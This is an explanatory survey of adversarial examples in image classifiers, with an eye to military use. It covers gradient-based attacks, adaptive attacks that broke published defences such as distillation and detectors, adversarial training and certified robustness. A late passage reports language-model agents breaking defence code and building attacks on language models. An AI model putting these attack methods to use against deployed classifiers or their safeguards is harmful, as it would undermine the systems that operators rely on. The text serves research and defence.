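# Adversarial robustness in machine learning: why security researchers call it unsolved, and what that means for military AI

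## How small changes to an input make a classifier fail

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to cause errors. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "truck" or "cat" to a picture. A change too slight for a person to notice is often enough to make a classifier mislabel a picture, even though the correct label is still the same. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

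More than a decade of research has not stopped small input changes from making classifiers fail. This weakness matters most where an opponent has a reason to look for inputs that cause failures, and war is the clearest example. Whether a military system could resist such attacks depends partly on why the failures happen. A few lines of arithmetic explain them in simple models, but researchers still disagree about the cause in large networks.

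### Scores, gradients and budgets

A classifier takes in a list of numbers and returns a score for each class. For an image, the numbers are pixel values, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour image 224 pixels on a side has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The classifier combines these numbers into scores using adjustable parameters called weights, then converts the scores into probabilities, which researchers read as the model's confidence. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error, on a large set of labelled examples.

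A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. In the keynote lecture *Wild Patterns*, Biggio (2025) worked through a spam filter of this kind. The word "start" has a weight of +2, and "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year" have +1 each, so an email with all five scores +6. Anything above zero counts as spam. The spammer changes "start" to "st4rt" and "bang" to "b4ng", which removes three points, and adds the harmless word "campus", which has a weight of −4. The score drops to −1, so the email gets through, and people can still read it.

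That spammer could tell from the weights which words to change. A deep network's weights can't be read this way, because its inputs pass through many layers with nonlinear steps in between. The attacker instead computes the input gradient, which is the direction of change in the input that most quickly raises the loss, the measure of the model's error. The gradient has one number for each pixel value, showing how quickly the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Training uses nearly the same calculation to adjust the weights, but the attacker uses it to adjust the image and leaves the weights fixed.

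A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to change. The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one. In their 2017 survey *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli distinguished white-box attacks, made with full knowledge of the model, from black-box attacks, made without access to its internals. They added that even a black-box attacker knows a good deal, since anyone attacking an animal classifier can guess that it was trained on pictures of animals.

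Researchers usually cap the size of an attacker's change with a single number, the perturbation budget, written as epsilon (ε). Its value depends on how they measure size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. A common L-infinity budget for small colour images is 8/255, which lets every value move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. In a picture with 3,072 values, an L2 budget of 0.5 would let an attacker move one value by half its range, or all of them by a little over two steps each. Both norms are mathematically convenient stand-ins for how visible a change is to a person, but they are less suited to physical attacks, such as painting an object.

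Evasion of this sort is older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli traced the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen edits could get spam past linear filters. Early in 2013, Šrndić and Laskov reported that a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files was almost immune to evasion. Their most aggressive attack worked on 0.025% of files, compared with 50% for a linear detector. Later that year, Biggio, Corona and colleagues first presented *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), in which they used a gradient-based attack to evade nonlinear detectors and small neural networks. They could do this without seeing the target model by training a substitute on similar data. In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov used the same attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

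### The smallest change that works

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), published that December by a group at Google and several other institutions, drew wide attention. The group took a correctly classified image, picked a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change, in L2 length, that would make the network give that label. The smallest change can't be computed exactly for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label. They adjusted the weighting until the change was about as small as it could be while still producing the wrong label.

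The search succeeded on every image the researchers tried, in every network they studied. These included AlexNet, which had won the main image-recognition contest the year before, and a network with about a billion parameters. In the published AlexNet examples, the network labeled every altered picture "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two brightness steps.

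Most of the measurements used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One small network misclassified only 1.64% of ordinary test digits, yet changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on its training digits to zero. Random noise did far less harm, which shows that the direction of a change matters much more than its size. With noise at a standard deviation of 1, the digits were hardly readable, but classification was still right 51% of the time.

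Szegedy and colleagues also found that an adversarial example made for one model tends to fool another, which is called transfer. They split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. A and C had the same design, while B had layers of different sizes. The table gives the error rates on test digits altered to fool A.

| Change to the test digits | Network A | Network B (same data, different design) | Network C (separate data, same design) |
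|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A (about 0.06) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Same change, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The error on C is only 5.9% because a minimal change barely crosses A's boundary between two labels, and C's boundary is in a slightly different place. When the change goes past A's boundary by some margin, the error on C rises to 43%, about sixteen times the rate for noise of the same size. Other pairings across the two halves gave error rates between 22% and 50%. An attacker can therefore train their own model, attack it, and use the result against a system whose internals they have never seen.

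Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets, too rare to turn up in a test set but scattered so densely that one lies near every image, much as there is a rational number near every real number.

### One step along the gradient

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, rejected the pockets. Their argument starts from a linear model with weights w and input x, whose score is the sum w·x. Add a change η and the score becomes w·x + w·η. Suppose the L-infinity budget allows each input to move by at most ε. The largest possible rise comes from moving every input by the full ε, upward where its weight is positive and downward where its weight is negative:

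η = ε · sign(w)

Every change now moves the score in the same direction. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score rises by ε × m × n. Reversing the sign of every change lowers it by the same amount. The effect grows in proportion to n, even though the limit on the change to each input, ε, stays the same.

The colour picture above has 150,528 inputs. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each input shifts by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, the aligned shift moves the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the signs of the shifts are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical movement grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, which gives about 0.015. Under the usual logistic conversion, a score of +2 means 88% confidence in the right class. Random noise leaves that confidence almost unchanged, but the aligned shift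 lowers the score to −3.9 and the confidence to 2% without visibly changing the picture.

A deep network is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it is close enough, because designers favour nearly linear components that are easy to train. Near a given image, the input gradient then plays the part of the weights. If J is the loss and y the correct label, the attack is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

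This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient calculation, where the earlier search needed a long optimisation.

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, which allows each pixel to change by a quarter of its full range, the method raised the error of a linear classifier for all ten digits to 99.9%. The error of a simpler linear model that only told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A maxout network, a deeper design then among the best, got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Changes of this size are visible, but people can still read the digits easily because the originals are almost pure black and white. In one demonstration on a large photograph classifier, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the label. Including altered examples in training reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

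The linear account also suggests why attacks transfer between models. Models that learn the same task from similar data tend to end up with similar weights, so shifting an input in a direction that fools one tends to fool the others. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks and averaged their answers. An attack aimed at only one network still gave the group an error rate of 87.9%. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The maxout network and a deliberately nonlinear model did so 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that linearity did not account for all the shared mistakes.

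### Rival explanations

Attacks that take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time do clearly better than a single step along the gradient. If networks were linear around each image, the single step would be the best attack available, so curvature must matter too. The linear account also doesn't explain why training produces weights that leave a model so exposed.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that this vulnerability comes from the data. They defined a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if some of that correlation survives the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. They claimed that ordinary image datasets contain many features that are useful but not robust. People cannot see these features, but classifiers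 learn to use them because training rewards anything that predicts the label.

In one experiment, researchers took the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and altered each one slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to a different class, chosen by a fixed rule. They then relabelled each picture with that class, so every label looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures got 43.7% of unaltered test pictures right, where guessing would give 10%. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, the figure was 63.3%. The alterations must therefore have contained features that help classify real pictures, rather than meaningless quirks of the first network. This also explains why alterations that fool one model often fool another, since models trained on similar data will pick up the same fragile features.

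The result has held up. Two researchers who began as sceptics independently reproduced the main finding, in responses collected by Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. One of them, Goh (2019), showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that robust features could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the random-label version, but found no such effect in the fixed-rule version. The other, Preetum Nakkiran, built adversarial examples that do not transfer between models and from which a new model learns nothing, and showed that they can arise in data with no fragile features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed in *Discussion and Author Responses* that adversarial examples can also come from defects in a model. Fragile features are therefore one of several causes, and probably the best demonstrated.

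Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) make a more recent, geometric proposal in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They asked how much of the space of possible images a network confidently assigns to one class. They started from random noise, adjusted the image along the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident of, say, "cat", and repeated this many times. Then they estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, they found about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. A different estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs.

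If the region of inputs that a network classifies as cats fills nearly every dimension, it passes close to every point, so any picture of a dog is very close to something the network calls a cat. This would explain why an attacker can push almost any image into almost any class, which the other accounts explain only vaguely. Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that the more robust ones had lower-dimensional regions, though even the most robust had regions of about 250 dimensions.

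The correlation across 18 networks cannot show whether high dimension and short distance are cause and effect, because both may describe the same weakness. The samples start as random noise, which varies in every direction. If a fragile network needs only a small change to become confident, the finished samples will still be mostly noise and will therefore count as nearly full-dimensional.

Researchers keep proposing other explanations. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) suggested that networks are vulnerable because they pack more concepts into a layer than it has dimensions, so disturbing one concept disturbs others. They showed that this packing is enough to create the vulnerability in small artificial networks. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports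 experiments in which vulnerability depends on the number of inputs, which is consistent with the linear argument. Several of these explanations could be true at once. Salvatore and colleagues, reviewing the rivals to their own theory, wrote that researchers had not agreed on why adversarial examples exist. Four months later, *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) listed most of the same explanations as still under consideration and proposed another.

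## Why most published defences were broken

Researchers have published hundreds of defences without first agreeing on why adversarial examples occur. Most of the defences that other researchers later attacked carefully have failed, usually in the same way. A defence holds when its designers test it against existing attacks. Someone then writes an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that particular defence, and the classifier's accuracy collapses. In many of these cases, the defence had only made the gradient useless to the attacker, who could still find inputs that the classifier got wrong.

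### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the best-known early defence. It changes the softmax, the formula that turns a network's class scores z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses it to relabel the training images with probabilities, so that a digit might be labelled 80% seven and 20% one. The defender then trains a second network of the same design on these new labels at the same temperature. After training, the defender sets the temperature back to 1.

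Papernot and colleagues expected distillation to give a smoother model that reacts less to small changes in its input. They tested it with an attack that alters a few pixels at a time. On MNIST, distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45%, and on CIFAR-10 from 87.89% to 5.11%. The gradients that attackers rely on shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

That shrinkage was mostly a numerical artefact. Training at temperature 100 divides every score by 100, so the network learns to produce scores roughly 100 times larger. After training, the scores are no longer divided. If the right class would normally lead the runner-up by 5, it now leads by 500, and the runner-up's probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero, so the gradient also becomes zero and the attack has no direction to follow. But multiplying all the scores by 100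 does not change which one is largest, so the boundaries between classes need not have moved.

Carlini and Wagner modified the attack in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (July 2016). They divided the scores by the temperature before computing the gradient and slightly changed how the attack picks pixels. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same month, Papernot and McDaniel's *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* reported that distillation also cut the fast gradient sign method's success rate from 88% to under 1.5%.

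### The Carlini and Wagner attack

A month later Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, presented a much stronger attack, which became a standard test. Given an image x and a wrong label t, it looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term is the squared L2 size of the change. The second is a penalty that falls to zero once the network gives the label t:

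f(x′) = max( largest rival score − score of t, −κ )

Both scores are taken before the softmax. When κ is zero, the search stops widening the gap between them as soon as t has the higher score. With a larger κ, it continues until t leads by κ.

Szegedy and colleagues had minimised a similar sum in 2013, but with a loss computed from the probabilities. Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties and found that this usual choice was the worst, needing changes up to three times as large as the best. The gradient of such a loss averaged about one millionth near the original image and about one half near the adversarial example. A constant c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later, when the search should keep the change small. Raw scores change almost linearly between the two images, so one value of c works throughout.

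The attack still has to find that value of c. If c is too small, the search barely leaves the original image, and if it is too large, the result is needlessly distorted. Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of binary search for the smallest c that worked, with up to 10,000 gradient steps in each round. To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, they wrote it as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which stays in that range for any w, and searched over w.

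This attack and two variants, one for the L-infinity norm and one for the number of pixels changed, each fooled distilled networks on 100% of images from both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Raising the temperature from 1 to 100 did not affect how large a change the L2 attack needed. With κ at 40, nearly every adversarial example made on an ordinary network also fooled a distilled one. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why the fast gradient sign method kept failing on distilled networks even after they divided by the temperature.

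The defence's inventors accepted the result in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2017), writing that distillation "can now be evaded". They blamed gradient masking, in which a defence destroys the gradients that attacks need without reducing the model's errors. Papernot, McDaniel and others had already described the effect in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). There, the fast gradient sign method beat distillation at every temperature once they computed the gradient on an undistilled substitute model. In the 2017 paper, Papernot and McDaniel proposed a new version of distillation with an extra class for suspicious inputs, but they tested it only on MNIST and called the evaluation preliminary.

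### Ten detectors

Some defences try to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of labelling them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven recent papers and evaded all of them. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

Some detectors relied on quirks of a dataset. One measured activity in statistical components that natural images hardly use. It worked on MNIST because the images' border pixels are almost always exactly black, and the attacks changed them. On CIFAR-10, which has no such borders, the difference between natural and adversarial images disappeared.

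Other detectors had learned patterns specific to weak attacks. One, a small network that read the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the examples made by simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner tested it against their own stronger attack, still made without knowledge of the detector. The best version they could train caught 81% of the examples and also rejected 28% of ordinary pictures. They then combined the classifier and detector into a single function, with "adversarial" as an eleventh class, and attacked that function to evade the detector deliberately. The detector failed completely. The average change to the pictures grew by 34% but was still invisible.

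A first adaptive attack can also fail because the attack itself is flawed. One detector, which measured how much a network's answers varied when some of its units were randomly switched off, still caught 60% of adversarial examples after the first attempt. Its designers could easily have taken that as success. Carlini and Wagner traced the attack's failure to a badly scaled loss, and an attack with a different formulation evaded the detector.

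### Three ways to hide a gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) gave a more general diagnosis in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They used the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where a defence's design necessarily denies the attacker a useful gradient. They found three forms and a way to get around each.

Shattered gradients come from a step that has no derivative, or a misleading one. For example, a simple denoising filter might round every pixel value to the nearest of eight evenly spaced levels, 0.143 apart. If a pixel goes from 0.48 to 0.49, the filter still outputs 0.43, so the derivative is zero. The attacker gets round this by running the picture through the real filter, computing the classifier's gradient at the filtered picture, and using that gradient as if the filter had left the picture unchanged. If the gradient shows that a brighter pixel would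 help the attack, and the attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255, or 0.031, the attacker can raise the value from 0.48 to 0.511. This is past the halfway point between two levels, so the filter now outputs 0.57.

Most pixels are too far from a halfway point to cross it. If the values are evenly spread, about 22% will cross, and each of those will jump by 0.143. The average shift reaching the classifier is then 0.22 × 0.143, or 0.031, the same as without the filter. So although the stand-in is wrong for nearly every pixel, it is right on average, which is enough for an attack that takes many steps. Athalye and colleagues called this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation and used it against real defences based on rounding and JPEG compression. For filters that change the picture more, the attacker can use a different smooth function that resembles the filter.

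Random gradients come from defences that alter the picture or the network differently each time. A gradient computed for one random change is unreliable for the next, so the attacker averages gradients over many changes, a method called expectation over transformation. One defence resized each photograph at random and padded it to a fixed size. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a broader one as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used averaging to reduce the accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

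Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence repeatedly feeds its output back in, for example to search for a clean picture close to the one it received. With so many steps, the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows enormous. The attacker can avoid this with a change of variables. If the defence pulls every picture towards those that an image generator can produce, the attacker searches over the generator's inputs instead of over pixels. Every candidate is then a picture that the defence should leave unchanged, so the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

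Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. The table gives robust accuracy, which is the share of images still classified correctly under attack. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

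| Defence | Images | Robust accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros) | CIFAR-10 | 0%* |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector using distances to neighbouring inputs) | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations (compression, rebuilding from clean patches and others) | ImageNet | 0%* |
| Stochastic activation pruning (switches off units at random) | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
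| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the picture towards a more probable one) | CIFAR-10 | 9%* |
| Defense-GAN (replaces the picture with a generator's closest match) | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The starred figures are for the defence alone, although its designers also proposed combining it with adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had 30% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training alone had about 50%, so adding the encoding made the model less robust. Adding PixelDefend to adversarial training gave no improvement.

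Defense-GAN's 55% is also less reassuring than it looks. The change of variables produced adversarial examples that would defeat a perfect version of the defence every time. Many of them failed against the real version because it only approximates the closest match, but a separate attack using a differentiable stand-in succeeded 45% of the time. The defences in the last two rows, notably the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, do not hide their gradients and proved roughly as robust as their designers had claimed.

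### Thirteen more, after designers had learned to test

Researchers then got better at testing their defences. Almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke all thirteen of the recent defences they took from the leading conferences, using only known tools. The designers had often tested with an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adjusting it to their own.

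One defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the network's output jump at the slightest change in input. Combined with adversarial training, its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.0%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each step of their attack, which smoothed out the jumps.

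Another defence relied on random noise changing the network's scores more for adversarial examples than for ordinary pictures. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. This method can detect standard attacks because they produce examples that are either unusually close to a boundary or unusually confident. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each picture until its scores matched those of a real picture from another class. Once they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none. In a third case, much of the apparent protection came from a final step that took an exponential and then a logarithm. These operations cancel out mathematically, but they made the gradients unstable, and removing them broke the defence.

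Tramèr and colleagues chose these thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, and noted that some of the ideas might still have merit. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work had shown to be ineffective. It also found 211 distinct defence papers with public code, so most published defences may never have faced a serious outside attack. The ICLR 2018 study is a better guide to the failure rate because it covered every accepted defence of the kind it examined. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a "persistent cycle" of defences being proposed and then broken.

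### Does a broken defence still cost the attacker anything?

Athalye and colleagues pointed out that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can work. This makes the record look worse than it would if defences were judged by how much harder they make an attack, since a defence that an expert can break may still stop less skilled attackers.

Some broken defences forced attackers to make larger changes. Distillation raised the average L2 change from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Even a change of 0.60, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, alters each value by less than three brightness steps. One of the ten detectors did better on MNIST, raising the average from 2.05 to 3.81, where people begin to notice the change, but it did not work at all on CIFAR-10.

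A defence can also increase the computing time an attack needs. The attack on k-winners-take-all needed about two million gradient calculations per picture, compared with 400 for a long run of an ordinary attack. Athalye and colleagues argued that slowing an attacker down does not count as robustness. That seems right when the attacker can prepare in advance, but the delay might matter to one who has to respond within seconds. Both k-winners-take-all and thermometer encoding also made the attacker's job easier by weakening the adversarial training they were supposed to improve.

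Secrecy probably hinders attackers more than most of these defences do. Tramèr and colleagues noted that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, which is a serious obstacle for an attacker who can neither inspect nor query the system. But secrecy is fragile protection. When Carlini and Wagner attacked one detector on MNIST knowing the classifier but not the detector's parameters, 84% of their examples evaded detection, and 98% did with somewhat larger changes to the images.

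*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) observes that algorithms needing little compute break image defences far better than a person could by hand, which is unusual in computer security. But an expert still has to adapt the algorithm to the defence, and in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues insisted that this step could not be automated.

In March 2025, Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave language model agents the code of 51 real defence implementations. They counted a defence as broken if its accuracy under attack fell below half its accuracy on unaltered pictures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 21%. The most expensive model cost $3.74 per defence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of 24 tidy versions written as teaching exercises, so messy research code was a large part of the difficulty.

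Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, and produced working attacks on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked. When a gradient existed but did not point in a useful direction, the agents never showed the human attackers' skill at finding the right fix.

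The scores rose quickly. In the version published that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported scores of 30% for Claude Opus 4 and 37% for the best combination of agents. Agents have improved greatly since then, so a current one would very likely break more defences. They can now invent attacks as well as apply them. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code to develop algorithms for attacking language models, and these clearly outperformed more than thirty existing methods.

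## How far adversarial training and certified guarantees have got

Most of the strongest image classifiers since 2018 have relied on adversarial training, which held up in that year's test of defences. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried it in 2014 with their one-step attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues gave the method its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017).

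### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The average is taken over pictures x with correct labels y. The inner part finds the change δ, within the perturbation budget, that raises the loss most. The outer part then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered picture. If this worst-case loss were close to zero, almost no attack within the budget could succeed.

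Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random point inside the budget and takes small steps along the input gradient, moving any value that goes over the budget back to the limit. On CIFAR-10 they allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 out of 255 and took seven steps of size 2. A value that starts 5 above its original and rises twice would be 9 above, so the attack lowers it to 8 above.

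The inner attack has to be strong. Networks trained on one-step examples with a large budget learned to recognise those examples and had no resistance to PGD. To check whether PGD was itself missing much worse inputs, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures. The runs ended in many different places but at nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, so a network that resisted PGD would also resist other gradient-based attacks. They acknowledged that isolated, worse inputs could still exist.

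Robust classification also needs a larger network. The boundary between two classes must avoid a whole box of possible changes around each picture, so it needs a more complicated shape. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks gave every picture the same label, although they could learn the task from ordinary pictures. For CIFAR-10, the researchers made their network ten times wider.

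"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that an adversarially trained MNIST network had a clean accuracy of 98.8% and, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, a robust accuracy of 89.3% under the strongest attack tried. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 87.3% and robust accuracy was 45.8%. The paper calls the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory" but concludes that secure neural networks are "within reach". Even the MNIST network's accuracy fell sharply when the attacker slightly exceeded the budget used in training.

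### Scores since 2017

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores defended classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scores 44.04%. The best score rose to about 60% with work published in 2019, 66% in 2020 and 71% in 2023. In April 2026, the leading model had 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on unaltered images. It came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) and was trained with 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10's own training set. The leaderboard's newest entries also date from 2024.

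*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 186 defended models from the leaderboard with undefended ones, reported a slightly higher best CIFAR-10 score of 75.28%, with 93.6% clean accuracy. The top model, MeanSparse, is Bartoldson and colleagues' network with an added operation that suppresses small variations in its internal values. RobustBench now lists it at 73.10%, because a further attack replaced the added operation with a differentiable stand-in, the technique Athalye and colleagues used in 2018. The apparent gain of 1.6 points was probably gradient masking again.

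Other entries have fallen further. One fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% when the evaluators added examples transferred from a related model. AutoAttack is much better than the tests designers once chose for themselves, but it does not adapt to each defence. Its scores are therefore upper limits on robustness, and scores from different attacks are not strictly comparable.

The table gives the best known results on four tests. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes.

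| Test and budget | Best robust accuracy | Same model, clean accuracy | Best undefended model, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 73.7% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.3%* | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 42.7% | 75.2% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.1%* | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The starred scores are for MeanSparse models and come from AutoAttack alone, so they may be too high. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, the further attack lowered MeanSparse's score by 2.5 points and moved it out of first place.

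### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Papers on defences usually omit the last column. Bunzel argued that this prevents anyone deciding whether to use a defended model from seeing how much accuracy they would lose. On CIFAR-10, the best defended model gets 6.3% of unaltered pictures wrong, over twelve times the best undefended model's 0.5%.

Part of that gap comes from comparing different network designs. When Bunzel compared defended models only with undefended models of the same design, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. Recent models do better than these averages. One that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one has 95.2% clean accuracy and 69.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.8% and 0% for RobustBench's undefended reference model.

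If Ilyas and colleagues are right that classifiers learn useful but fragile features, adversarial training should somewhat reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, because it teaches a model to ignore information that helps classify them. More training data can make up for some of the loss, but the CIFAR-100 results suggest that this gets harder as the number of classes grows.

### Certified robustness from random noise

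A high score under attack shows only that the attacks tried so far have failed. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated budget alters the model's answer. One method calculates the range of values that each part of the network could take for any input change within the budget. The ranges usually grow looser at every layer, so the method works best on small networks trained specially for it. One such network, a five-layer model from 2020 listed on RobustBench, has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at the usual CIFAR-10 budget, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

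Randomized smoothing works with networks of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for the version that uses Gaussian noise. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, has an ordinary classifier label them all, and takes the most common label as the answer. If p₁ is the probability of the top class under noise, p₂ that of the runner-up, and σ the standard deviation of the noise, the answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

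R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If p₁ is 0.99, p₂ is at most 0.01, and using that limit simplifies the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁). With noise of σ = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, R = 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst classifier that would still label 99% of the noisy copies correctly. For a given change to the picture, that classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the change. The boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the original picture, the distance beyond which 1% of the copies land. Each standard deviation is 0.5, so the picture has to move 1.16 before half the copies are on the wrong side. Every other classifier that labels 99% of the copies correctly does at least as well, so the defender needs to know nothing else about the network.

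A change of length 1.16, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, moves each value by 1.16/√150,528, or 0.003 on a scale of 0 to 1. That is about three quarters of one brightness step out of 255. An attacker who concentrates the change can take one value from 0 to 1 but not two, so the guarantee does not cover turning a single black pixel white, which changes three values. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of the picture and contains 7,500 values. Changing each by half its range gives a length of about 43, or roughly 37 times the certified radius of 1.16.

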